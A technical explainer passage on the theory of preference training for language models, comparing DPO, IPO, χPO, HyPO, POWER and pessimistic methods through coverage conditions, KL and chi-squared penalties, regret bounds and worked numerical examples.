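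1. The second poor response appears exactly once, which has a probability of at least 1/e, or 37%.
2. The annotator prefers it to the good response, which has a probability of 27%.

Both happen at least 9.9% of the time. DPO then raises the probability of the second poor response as far as it can. Rashidinejad and Tian consider only policies in which no response is more than e times as likely as another, which limits the damage. The best such policy produces the good response 58% of the time, compared with 42% for the policy DPO learns after the unlucky label.

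Their Proposition 1 shows that for every N of at least 2 and every positive β, there are cases like this one in which DPO, IPO and SimPO have regret above 0.15 with probability at least 9.9%. The same is true of χPO when β is at most 1/3. This doesn't contradict χPO's guarantees, which assume that the labelled responses came from the reference policy.

In Proposition 2, which concerns Type II, the reference policy is already the best policy available, so any regret after preference training means that training made it worse. The good response is common in that policy's output but rare in the data, and by chance an annotator rejects it. With at least three comparisons, DPO, SimPO and DPO+SFT then have a regret above 0.1, again with a probability of at least 9.9%. The same is true of IPO and χPO when the parameter that controls their penalty is at most 1.

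These results are evidence against relying on a penalty as well as against dropping one. DPO, IPO and χPO all tie the policy to the reference policy, but they still fail because staying close to it doesn't help when the labelled responses came from somewhere else. An unpenalised policy has even less protection against Type II. If the starting model often produces a response, that is some evidence that the response is good, but the unpenalised objective doesn't use this evidence. The policy then depends entirely on the labels, so the data must cover good responses densely enough that a few chance rejections don't matter.

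### Pessimism

Pessimism needs only single-policy coverage. It scores each response by a low estimate of its reward, deducting more where there is less data. Zhu and colleagues' version takes the fitted reward weights and every other set of weights reasonably consistent with the labels. It estimates each policy's value using the set least favourable to that policy, then picks the policy with the highest value.

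With high probability the true weights are in the collection, so the low estimate does not exceed the true value of any policy, including the one the method picks. The remaining error is the one on π*, and its size depends only on how well the data covers π*. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same level of coverage.

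In the four-response problem, the uncertainty about how a₁ and a₂ compare with a₃ doesn't shrink as n grows, because it depends on the single label. The uncertainty about a₄ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The deductions therefore keep the scores of a₁ and a₂ low, whatever that label was. With little data, a pessimistic policy may settle for a₃, but this loses only 0.1.

Lee and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their coefficient. The pessimistic policy's regret is at most

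2γ·√(C* − 1)

where C* is the coefficient for the best policy alone. Its score for a policy is the average learned reward minus γ√(C(π) − 1). For policies that always write the same summary, the forum-post example works out as follows.

| Summary | Share of the data | Learned reward | Deduction | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| B | 39% | 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
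| C | 1% | 4 | 3.96 | 0.04 |

The pessimistic policy writes B, the best summary, so its regret is zero. Its regret bound is 1.0, compared with 7.9 for the greedy policy, which uses the same reward model and data.

This calculation requires γ, the size of the reward model's error. A developer who guessed 0.2 instead of 0.40 would deduct too little and still pick C, while one who guessed 3 would deduct too much and pick A only because it is the most common summary. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs both γ and the probability of each response in the data, and that the bounds a developer can prove on γ may be too loose to be useful.

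Computation is another obstacle. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for the low estimate when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, but say their algorithm may not be possible to implement directly when the reward model is a neural network. Rashidinejad and Tian note that several methods with guarantees for more general reward models involve intractable computations.

Their own method, POWER, avoids this by reducing a pessimistic objective to a single training loss, and its guarantee requires only single-policy coverage. It prevents the Type I failure in their example once the dataset and the weight on the pessimistic term are large enough. On the Type II example, its regret is above 0.2. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the data there covers the good response poorly. They therefore add a second technique, which adjusts the labels during training so that rarely compared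 pairs of responses have little effect and the policy's preference within each such pair stays close to its initial value.

Rashidinejad and Tian tested the combination on Llama-3-8B, using a benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4-Turbo's, after adjusting for length. With about 7,000 existing comparisons from the HelpSteer2 dataset, the model won 31.5% of the time when trained with the combined method and 18.5% with DPO. When they built the comparisons from the starting model's own responses, the figures were 47.2% and 40.9%. The larger gain on existing comparisons fits their explanation, but on the bigger UltraFeedback dataset the two gains were similar, at 4.5 and 4.8 points respectively. Their method also adjusts for response length during training, so the comparison with DPO doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism.

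Pessimism also can't correct a mistake that annotators make consistently. If A, B and C each made up a third of the data, all three would get the same deduction. If the reward model still scored C at 4 because annotators like padding, the pessimistic policy would write C, as the greedy one does.

Where the labels are sound, though, a developer would want equal deductions, because they leave the policy free to move to the best response, however rarely the starting model produced it. A KL penalty discourages that move even when the data supports it. But a KL penalty is much easier to compute, and Zhu and colleagues offer their analysis as a rationale for InstructGPT's, which they see as keeping the policy within the region the data covers.

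## How a KL penalty reduces the coverage needed

Zhu and colleagues' rationale for the KL penalty is that it keeps the policy where the data is. Song and colleagues make this precise by proving that a penalised policy can drift only a limited distance from the reference policy, so the data needs to cover only the policies within that distance. A stronger penalty shortens the distance.

### A limit on drift

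Suppose every score from the reward model lies between −R′ and R′, which developers can ensure by clipping or normalising the scores. Let π̂ now be the policy that maximises the penalised objective. The reference policy has a KL divergence of zero from itself, so it pays no penalty, and π̂ must do at least as well:

(average score of π̂) − β·KL(π̂‖π_ref) ≥ average score of π_ref

The two average scores can't differ by more than 2R′, so

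KL(π̂‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β

This is Song and colleagues' Lemma 4.1. With R′ = 5, the limit is 100 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) at β = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at β = 0.01. The limit depends only on the ratio of R′ to β, so doubling every score weakens the penalty as much as halving β. A value of β therefore means little unless the scale of the scores is known.

The lemma fails if the reward model's scores have no limit, because an arbitrarily high score for an unseen response could outweigh any penalty.

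Theorem 4.2 turns the limit on drift into a limit on regret. Let ε be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses, and let C be the highest ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) among all policies within 2R′/β of the reference policy. Then, leaving out a constant,

regret ≤ C·√ε

The proof adds and subtracts the learned averages, as it does for the unpenalised policy. The KL terms cancel, leaving the reward model's errors on π̂ and on the best policy. π̂ lies inside the KL ball, as does the best policy if the true rewards stay within the same limits. Coverage of the KL ball is therefore enough.

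### Exchanging the penalty for breadth

As β falls, the ball grows and the data has to cover more policies. The data may have to cover every policy even before β reaches zero, because no policy's KL divergence from the reference policy can exceed log(1/p), where p is the reference probability of the rarest response. Once 2R′/β passes that value, the ball contains every policy.

In the forum-post example, the rarest summary has a reference probability of 1%, so log(1/p) is about 4.6. The learned scores run from 1 to 4, so their range of 3 replaces 2R′. The ball therefore contains every policy once β is below about 0.65. For 20-token replies, the rarest response has a probability of at most 10⁻⁹⁰, so log(1/p) is at least 207. With R′ = 5, the limit on drift reaches 207 nats at β ≈ 0.05.

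The table below shows the loss from each side of this tradeoff in the forum-post example. The loss from the penalty is how far the policy would fall short of always writing B, the good summary, if the reward model were perfect. The loss from the reward model is the further shortfall caused by its score of 4 for C, the worthless padded summary.

| β | Limit on KL | Actual KL | Highest ratio to the reference policy | Loss from the penalty | Loss from the reward model |
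|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 3.5 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.27 | 10.8 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.97 | 53.7 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 4.48 | 98.7 | 0.03 | 1.95 |

The total loss is about 0.54 at both β = 2 and β = 1, because weakening the penalty removes about as much loss as the reward model's mistake adds. Below β = 1, the mistake adds far more loss than the weaker penalty removes. If the developer collected enough comparisons with C to correct C's score, the last column would be zero and β = 0.25 would be the best of the four settings.

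Theorem 4.2 covers only the harm from the reward model's errors. Song and colleagues measure regret on the penalised objective, against the best policy under the same penalty. A very large β makes this regret tiny, but the policy then barely improves on the reference policy.

### Why a small KL divergence can hide a huge ratio

The theorem is useful only if C is small. As the earlier example of a rare response showed, a low KL divergence doesn't guarantee that, and with a rarer response the gap is far wider. Take a response that the reference policy produces with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰. Suppose a policy produces it 10% of the time and otherwise resembles the reference policy. Its KL divergence is

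0.1·log(0.1/e⁻¹⁰⁰) + 0.9·log 0.9 ≈ 9.7 nats

but the ratio of probabilities is 0.1·e¹⁰⁰, or about e⁹⁸. A divergence of 9.7 nats isn't extreme. The summarisation policies that Song and colleagues trained with DPO and a variant of it ended up, on average, between 27 and 69 nats from their reference policies.

A KL-penalised policy could still often produce a response that the reference policy almost never produces. If rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the closed form for the optimal policy limits the ratio of its probabilities to the reference policy's to exp(2R′/β), which is e¹⁰⁰ for R′ = 5 and β = 0.1. Suppose a response has probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰ under the reference policy, and the reward model scores it at 5 and everything else at −5. Before rescaling, the penalised optimum multiplies the rare response's probability by e⁵⁰ and everything else's by e⁻⁵⁰. This makes the two about equal,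 so the policy produces the rare response about half the time.

If the rare response's true reward were −5, the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's output would be 100·e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴², which is too small to detect with any held-out sample.

Because of this weakness, Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage isn't enough for a KL-penalised policy. Later results are broadly consistent with this. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), the known guarantees for this kind of KL penalty without pessimism either assume all-policy coverage or need a number of comparisons that can grow exponentially as the penalty weakens. Adding pessimistic reward estimates reduces the requirement to single-policy coverage and removes the exponential growth.

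### A penalty that grows as fast as the error

Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness to the logarithm in the KL divergence. A root-mean-square error of e on the data can become an average error of e·√C_avg(π) on a policy π, where C_avg is the average coverage ratio. The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio, so the possible error grows faster than the penalty.

They propose penalising C_avg itself, which equals the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy up to a constant and a change of scale. A penalty of β·C_avg always catches up with the error, because for any value of C_avg

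e·√C_avg − β·C_avg ≤ e²/(4β)

However far the policy drifts, the amount by which the reward model overrates it, less the penalty, stays below a fixed limit. Putting this into the regret calculation gives

regret ≤ e·√C* + β·C* + e²/(4β)

where C* is the average ratio for the good policy you want to match. No other policy's coverage appears. Setting β to e/(2√C*) makes the right-hand side 2e·√C*, which is a single-policy guarantee.

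Suppose a tenth of a policy's output consists of responses that it makes e⁹⁸ times as likely as the reference model does. The KL penalty at β = 0.1 is then about 1 point of reward, while the chi-squared penalty is more than 10⁴⁰ points, so training with the chi-squared penalty would never produce such a policy.

Huang and colleagues build this into χPO, their variant of DPO. χPO replaces DPO's log z, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), with z + log z. The z term comes from the chi-squared penalty and the log z term from a KL penalty. They keep the KL penalty because a chi-squared penalty alone can push a response's probability to exactly zero, and DPO's algebra then no longer works.

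With scores in a range of 10 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the combined penalty has a ratio of at most 101, whereas under the KL penalty the limit is e¹⁰⁰. The two penalties aren't equally strong at the same β, so it is fairer to compare them at weights that guarantee the same ratio. To guarantee a ratio of 101, a KL penalty would need a weight of about 2.2. At that weight, a one-point advantage in score multiplies a response's relative probability by only 1.6, so the policy could hardly act on what the reward model had learned correctly.

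The guarantee for χPO depends on the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, single-policy coverage isn't enough for any method, even one that only has to choose between two candidate descriptions of the preferences.

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) finds a related contrast when regret is measured on the penalised objective. Under a KL penalty, a pessimistic method needs single-policy coverage, and this dependence is unavoidable. Under a family of stronger penalties that includes chi-squared, the guarantee requires neither pessimism nor a coverage condition. A developer still needs good data, because a strong penalty makes the target easier to reach by lowering the value of policies far from the reference policy.

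### Missing information or a poor algorithm

Huang and colleagues ask whether over-optimisation happens because the data lacks the information needed to avoid it, which no algorithm could fix, or because existing algorithms use the data badly. They construct an example with four responses and n comparisons in which both causes are present.

The reference policy produces a₀ with probability 1/2, a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, and a₃ otherwise. The reward model can be either of two reward functions. Both give a₀ a reward of 1/2 and a₃ a reward of 0. The first gives a₁ a reward of 1 and a₂ a reward of 0, and the second swaps those two rewards. Suppose the first is the true reward function.

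There is at least a 6% chance that neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in any comparison. In that case, the labels fit both functions equally well, and training may produce a reward model that matches the wrong one. No algorithm can determine from this data that a₁ is the best response. But the data covers a₀, and an algorithm could safely choose it.

For n = 1,000 and β = 1/√n ≈ 0.03, the policies trained on the wrong function behave very differently:

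- With the KL penalty, the policy produces the worthless a₂ more than 99.9% of the time.
- With the combined penalty, it produces a₂ about 0.8% of the time and a₀ about 99.2%.

Raising β to 0.1 would cut the KL-penalised policy's share of a₂ to 13%, but a larger β also stops the policy from moving towards responses that really are better. Huang and colleagues extend the example to two prompts and show that a KL penalty's regret shrinks no faster than 1/log n for any β, while χPO's shrinks like 1/√n. A developer needs four times as many comparisons to halve a regret of 1/√n, but has to square the number, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000, to halve a regret of 1/log n.

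On this view, the algorithm is at fault whenever the policy ends up worse than another policy that the data covers well. In that case, broader data and a better penalty are both remedies, but only broader data could have shown that a₁ was better than a₀.

Their experiment supports the claim that the new penalty is more forgiving. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, and GPT-4o judged the results against a baseline.

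| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting (first row), the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. At the smaller β, χPO avoided DPO's collapse, but its best result, 52.8% after two passes, was still below the 56.5% it reached at the larger β. Weakening the penalty therefore brought no gain on this dataset, even with χPO.

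### Imitation as a safeguard

Another proposal, from Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, adds some imitation to preference training. They start from a form of pessimism that is close to Zhu and colleagues' and also needs only single-policy coverage. The main difference is that they measure each policy's worst-case value relative to a baseline policy.

Searching for a separate worst case for every policy is impractical, so they reverse the order. They choose the reward function first and then the best policy for it. If the reversal leaves the answer unchanged, the whole problem reduces to one loss:

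DPO loss + ηβ·(average of −log π(y|x) over the baseline's responses)

The second term, weighted by η, is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss that developers already use to train models to imitate demonstrations. Liu, Lu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline, so the loss is lower when the policy keeps those responses likely.

Huang and colleagues object to the reversal, which is valid if the reward model can represent every weighted average of any two reward functions it can represent. This condition holds for weighted sums of fixed features but not for neural networks in general.

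In their four-response example, the original order means that a policy favouring a₂ is scored by the reward function in which a₂ is worthless, so a₀ is the safer choice. In the reversed order, the two functions tie, and the method may pick the wrong one, which leads the policy to favour a₂. If the reward model could represent the average of the two functions, which gives a₁ and a₂ 1/2 each, the method would choose it and the policy would have no reason to favour a₂. The imitation term doesn't break the tie when the baseline is the reference policy, because that policy produces a₁ and a₂ equally often.

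The objection removes the guarantee for neural networks, but it doesn't show that the method fails on them. A reward model limited to two functions is very artificial. Liu, Lu and colleagues report that their method outperformed DPO on two chat benchmarks with two series of models of about 7 billion parameters.

### When the labelled responses come from other models

Song and colleagues' theorem, like χPO's guarantee, assumes that the labelled responses come from the reference policy. Staying near the reference policy then means staying near the data. If the responses come from elsewhere, the coverage ratio has two parts:

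π(y|x)/μ(y|x) = [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] · [π_ref(y|x)/μ(y|x)]

A KL penalty limits only the first part, the policy's drift from the reference policy. Suppose the summaries people compared came from terse models that write the padded summary C once in 10,000 tries. The reference policy writes C 1% of the time, so its ratio to those models is already 100 before any training. If the reward model still gives C a score of 4, the optimal policy at β = 1 has a ratio of nearly 1,100. An infinitely strong penalty would reduce the ratio only to 100.

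The assumption fails in both papers' experiments. Both teams used Pythia models as the reference policy, but people and OpenAI's models wrote the summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' dataset. Song and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, which dates from 2023, the year before the model was released. Their results on these datasets therefore don't test the theorems under the conditions the proofs require.

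Liu, Lu and colleagues avoid the assumption by measuring coverage against the distribution of the data, whatever its source. Their baseline fits this approach because imitating the preferred responses pulls the policy towards the data even when the reference policy is far from it.

They apply the same reasoning to prompts. If a kind of prompt is ten times as common in use as in training, their bound on regret is also ten times as large. To check that their test prompts resembled the training prompts, they plotted both sets using two summary dimensions of a 1,536-dimensional representation. The sets overlapped, but a plot of two dimensions could easily leave out a difference that matters.

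This gap matters most for a developer who wants to rely on broad data. Adding responses from many other models makes the data more varied but also moves it away from the reference policy. The developer can limit this effect by keeping some of the reference policy's own responses. If they make up half of the labelled responses, μ(y|x) is at least half of π_ref(y|x), so no policy's ratio to the data can be more than twice its ratio to the reference policy. If they make up a tenth, the limit is ten times.

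## Why direct preference methods can favour responses the data never contains

Song and colleagues' guarantee for KL-penalised training requires a limit on the reward model's scores and a penalty on the responses the policy produces. DPO has neither, because it trains only on the labelled comparisons, without sampling from the policy or using a separate reward model whose scores a developer could clip. It can therefore lower the probability of both responses in a pair and raise the probability of a response that appears in no comparison.

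### What the loss leaves free

For each labelled pair, the DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x). Halving both probabilities therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and the loss doesn't determine which responses receive the freed probability.

In the forum-post example, suppose people compare only A with B and prefer B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. At β = 1, DPO fits these labels best when the policy writes B about 1.77 times as often as A. Many policies have this ratio, including the last two in this table.

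| Policy | Writes A | Writes B | Writes C | DPO loss | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.69 | 0 |
| First fit | 36% | 63% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Second fit | 3.6% | 6.4% | 90% | 0.58 | 3.8 |

The second fit produces B, the summary people preferred, only a sixth as often as the reference policy does. It usually produces C, the worthless padded summary, which appears in none of the comparisons.

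Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from an objective with a KL penalty, but the penalty doesn't stop the policy from favouring responses absent from the data. For the second fit, log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is −2.8 for A, −1.8 for B and +4.5 for C. The KL divergence includes all three values, but DPO uses only the difference between those for A and B, because only A and B have labels.

Xu and colleagues give a more extreme example with three responses. The reference policy produces y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never produces y₃. The data consists of one comparison, in which y₁ beat y₂, so the DPO loss is

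log(1 + [π(y₂)/π(y₁)]^β)

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when y₂ has no probability, however much probability y₁ has. A policy that produces y₁ 10% of the time and y₃ 90% of the time fits the comparison perfectly, as does one that always produces y₁. Training with a KL penalty could never lead to the first policy, because the reference policy gives y₃ zero probability.

The example completes the proof of Xu and colleagues' Theorem 4.1. The theorem says that every policy obtained by fitting a reward model and then maximising the penalised objective also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss can't be obtained this way. DPO therefore doesn't escape over-optimisation by skipping the reward model, because if a policy obtained by the two-step method exploits a mistake in the reward model, it also minimises the DPO loss.

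The second part requires y₃ to have a reference probability of exactly zero. If the reference policy could produce every response and rewards could take any value, each policy that minimised the DPO loss would be the penalised optimum for its own implicit reward. For instance, the second fit in the table is optimal for a reward model that scores C 6.3 points above B, which comparisons of A with B don't rule out. A developer who trains a separate reward model can rule out that score by clipping, but DPO has no score for C to clip.

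### Accurate implicit rewards are not enough

The three-response example is rather artificial because it has only one label. No label favours y₂, so the best fit makes the gap between the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ infinite. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that true rewards are bounded and that DPO's implicit rewards, after adjustment by the per-prompt constant, match the true rewards on the reference policy's responses with a mean squared error of at most ε. This is more than the DPO loss can ensure.

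Their Proposition 4.1 shows that even this isn't enough. Again, the reference policy produces y₁ and y₂ but never y₃. Suppose that the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ are both too low by √ε. The difference between them is still exactly right, so the shift has no effect on the DPO loss. But each response now has only e^(−√ε/β) times its optimal probability, and y₃ receives the rest:

- With an error of 0.1 and β = 1, y₃ gets 9.5%.
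- With an error of 0.1 and β = 0.1, y₃ gets 63%.
- With an error of 0.01 and β = 0.1, y₃ gets 9.5%.

At the usual small values of β, a slight error in reward becomes a large error in probability.

Song and colleagues conclude that the policy's value can be −∞ because they measure value by the penalised objective, and the KL divergence is infinite whenever the policy gives y₃ any probability. The harm to users is finite, because if all true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy that produces y₃ 63% of the time loses at most 0.63 points of reward. The same construction works for IPO, which also fixes the ratio of the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ but not their total.

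All-policy coverage fixes this problem. Song and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.1 that if no policy's coverage ratio exceeds C, DPO's regret is at most a constant times C·√ε, which is the same form of bound as for a KL-penalised policy.

When the data includes all three responses, y₃'s implicit reward must also be roughly right. The three implicit rewards can't all be too low by the same amount, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. More generally, if comparisons link all N possible responses to a prompt, they determine N − 1 probability ratios. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, these ratios determine the probability of each response.

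This remedy is impractical for language. With 10⁹⁰ possible replies of 20 tokens, C is at least 10⁹⁰, so the bound falls below 1 only if the mean squared error is below 10⁻¹⁸⁰.

Song and colleagues therefore propose HyPO, which adds the missing penalty to DPO. During training, it samples responses from the current policy and uses them to penalise the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. The samples need no labels. If training keeps the divergence within the limit that applies to a policy trained on clipped rewards, KL-ball coverage is enough for HyPO too.

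### Whether training can reach these policies

The examples so far show which policies fit the data, but Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* that training can't reach them. A gradient step changes a response's probability in proportion to its current probability, so if the reference policy gives y₃ a probability of zero, y₃ stays at zero throughout training. Gradient training that starts from the reference policy therefore can't produce Xu and colleagues' policy, even though that policy minimises the DPO loss. The same objection applies to the policy in Song and colleagues' Proposition 4.1.

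The objection is correct for responses with exactly zero probability, but language models don't usually assign zero probability to any response. They compute token probabilities with a softmax, which gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability. Even a string of 20 tokens, each with a probability of one in a billion, has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which training can still increase.

A fit can be misleadingly accurate even when no response has zero probability. In an appendix, Song and colleagues describe a response with a reference probability of 1/n⁴ whose implicit reward is too high by n, while all the others are exactly right. For n = 10, the response appears once in 10,000 draws and the mean squared error is 0.01, the same as for the error of 0.1 above. At β = 0.1, the mistake multiplies the response's probability relative to the others by e¹⁰⁰. If true rewards differ by only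 a point or two, the policy produces this response almost every time.

Whether training would create such a mistake is a separate question. Ma and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which each response has its own score, which can change without affecting the others. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a pair of labelled responses, DPO raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount. The scores of unlabelled responses don't change, but their probabilities do, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

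Suppose the preferred response starts at 10%, the rejected one at 80% and an unlabelled one at 10%. At first, lowering the rejected response's score frees more probability than the preferred response takes up, so the unlabelled response rises too. It reaches 15% when the two labelled responses are equally likely. If training continues, the preferred response takes most of the probability and the unlabelled one falls below 5%. If the two labelled responses had started equally likely, the unlabelled one would only have fallen. In this model, an unlabelled response gains probability only while the rejected response is more likely than the preferred one, and the gain is modest.

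Ma and colleagues also argue that DPO's loss can favour unseen responses less than other losses do. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to a response's probability is inversely proportional to that probability, so if the preferred response is four times as likely as the rejected one, its gradient is a quarter as large. They call a loss balanced if the two gradients are equal and opposite, and they count the usual reward-model loss as balanced. Their Theorem 7 implies that, after rescaling, balanced losses raise the probability of unseen responses more than DPO does.

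The theorem assumes that the model's ranking of responses is unrelated to people's, which is doubtful for a reference policy that has already learned from human demonstrations. Even when the assumption holds, the update formula implies that DPO raises the probability of unseen responses too, though by less. On average, the model overrates its most likely responses, and correcting this frees probability for the rest. Ma and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning's advantage on unseen responses comes from the KL penalty rather than the loss. This agrees with the explanations given by Xu and colleagues and by Song and colleagues.

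### How one comparison moves other responses

In a real network, responses share parameters, so training on one pair can change the score of a response that nobody labelled. Write g(y) for the gradient of log π(y|x) with respect to the network's parameters, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises y's probability fastest. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, show that, after one small DPO step on a labelled pair, the proportional change in any response's probability is approximately

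k · g(y)·[g(y_w) − g(y_l)]

where k is positive and the same for every response. An unlabelled response gains probability if the step that separates the preferred response from the rejected one also happens to favour it.

The preferred response can lose probability if it resembles the rejected one. Suppose g(y_w) = (1, 0) and g(y_l) = (2, 1). The difference is (−1, −1), so the proportional changes are −k for the preferred response and −3k for the rejected one. The loss falls because the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. But if each started at 10%, together they lose 0.4k of probability, which moves to other responses.

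The preferred response always does better than the rejected one in terms of proportional change in probability. Jian and colleagues also claim that it does better in absolute change, but they reverse an inequality in their proof when the two gradients point in similar directions, and the claim can fail. For example, if the preferred response falls by a tenth, from 50% to 45%, and the rejected one falls by a fifth, from 1% to 0.8%, the preferred response loses 5 percentage points and the rejected one loses only 0.2.

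According to the theorem on probability mass shift, if the preferred response becomes less likely, so does the rejected one, and the freed probability goes mainly to y*, the most likely response under the current model. If only the rejected response becomes less likely, the freed probability goes to the preferred response or to y*, depending on their current probabilities and how similar their gradients are. Training can therefore strengthen the starting model's tendencies even when no annotator approved of them.

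The proof of the first case assumes that y_w, y_l and y* have nearly all the probability, and that the remaining responses have little in common with the labelled pair. Under these assumptions, any probability that leaves the labelled pair must go to y*. The assumptions may be reasonable for short answers, such as those to the multiplication question in Jian and colleagues' test. They are unrealistic for a 100-token reply with 10³⁰ sensible versions, where even the most likely version may have a negligible probability. Most of the freed probability must then spread over many other replies.

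A weaker conclusion also applies to long replies. If two unlabelled responses are equally well aligned with a training step, the one with the higher current probability gains more probability. A response at 1% gains 1,000 times as much from one step as a response at 0.001%. But proportional gains compound over many steps, so an initially very rare response can still come to dominate if training keeps favouring it.

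Suppose a policy can write three summaries, of 100, 200 and 400 words, and training can change only how strongly it favours length. People prefer the 200-word summary to the 100-word one 73% of the time, so the best fit gives it an implicit reward 1 higher. Nobody labels the 400-word summary, which the reference policy writes once in a million tries. At β = 0.1, the probabilities change as follows.

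| Implicit reward gap so far | 100 words (rejected) | 200 words (preferred) | 400 words (unlabelled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.0001% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 88% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 95% | 4% |
| 1 | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

DPO appears to work for the first half of training, as the probability of the preferred summary rises to 95%, but by the end the policy almost never writes it. The data contains no extreme preferences, and the labels fit perfectly. As in the earlier summary-length example, the comparisons can't show whether people would like the longest summary best.

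Training against a reward model can fail in the same way as DPO. A reward model that scored summaries by length alone would give the three summaries scores of 0, 1 and 3, and the optimal policy with a KL penalty at β = 0.1 would be the same as in the last row. But a developer could clip the scores at 1, the highest value for any labelled summary. The policy would then produce the 400-word summary about 0.0002% of the time and the 200-word summary more than 99.99% of the time.

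### High-reward responses missing from the data

The unlabelled response may also be the best one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that DPO can't promote a high-reward response that never appears in the comparisons. They state in Theorem 4.1 that a gradient step leaves such a response's probability unchanged.

Read literally, the theorem conflicts with the analyses by Ma and colleagues and Jian and colleagues. If the probability of every unlabelled response stayed fixed, the total probability of the labelled responses would too. If only two responses were labelled, one preferred and one rejected, their probabilities could then never both fall. In the example that started at 10%, 80% and 10%, the unlabelled response rose to 15% even though its score never changed. A narrower version of the theorem is sound. No term in the DPO loss contains the unlabelled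 response, so no label directly rewards the policy for producing it. Its probability can still change, but its quality affects that change only if the network's features link it to labelled responses, as in Song and colleagues' example of correct extrapolation.

Pan and colleagues find that the probability of a response in the data rises if it wins more often there than the model's implicit rewards predict, and falls if it wins less often. For example, a response that beats its rivals 60% of the time becomes less likely if the model predicts 70%.

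They also derive a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. Let π_w(y|x) be the share of preferred responses that are y, and π_l(y|x) the share of rejected ones. If the data pairs preferred and rejected responses independently, then

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·[π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

A response that makes up 3% of the preferred responses and 1% of the rejected ones has a ratio of 3. Before rescaling, its probability triples at β = 1 and grows by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, at β = 0.1. For a response outside the data, both shares are zero, so the ratio is 0/0 and the formula gives no value. The same gap allowed the second fit in the forum-post example.

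Pan and colleagues analyse a form of online DPO that closes part of this gap. The preferred responses stay fixed, and may come from human writers or a stronger model, while the rejected responses are fresh samples from the current policy. For small β, they show that the gradient is approximately that of

(β/2)·[imitation loss on the preferred responses + (β/2)·KL(π‖π_ref)]

The KL term now applies to the policy's own output. If the policy starts to favour a response outside the data, that response soon appears in the comparisons as a rejected one, and training lowers its probability again. But the method treats every sample from the policy as rejected, whatever its quality, so training would also lower the probability of a summary that was better than the fixed preferred one.

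## Measurements of where the probability goes

When DPO makes both responses in a labelled pair less likely, other responses must become more likely. Researchers have looked for these increases by tracking the probabilities of chosen responses during training, and some have also examined what the trained models write. A fall in the chosen response's probability is a poor guide to quality, because it can accompany serious harm, no visible change or a real improvement.

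### Toy problems

In an early test from 2024, Xu and colleagues used eight prompts with eight possible responses each, few enough to track the probability of every response. Each prompt had one correct response. The policy was a small neural network, and the comparisons left out some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of some of these omitted responses, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23, nearly twice the 0.125 it would have if all eight were equally likely. A reward model fitted to the same comparisons also overrated some of the omitted responses, but reinforcement learning with a KL penalty kept them unlikely and found the correct ones.

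*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller version with four prompts, each with four responses, two of them unlabelled. DPO failed to suppress some of the unlabelled responses, most clearly on two of the prompts, while DPO with an added imitation term did better. But the test counts any probability on an unlabelled response as a failure, although the comparisons can't show whether that response is bad.

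In another 2024 simulation, Song and colleagues gave 500 responses random true rewards between −10 and 10. They generated 10,000 comparisons among 250 of the responses and treated each response as unrelated to the others. During DPO training, the average probability of the other 250 responses rose. These unlabelled responses were no worse on average than the labelled ones, but the comparisons contained no information about which of them were good.

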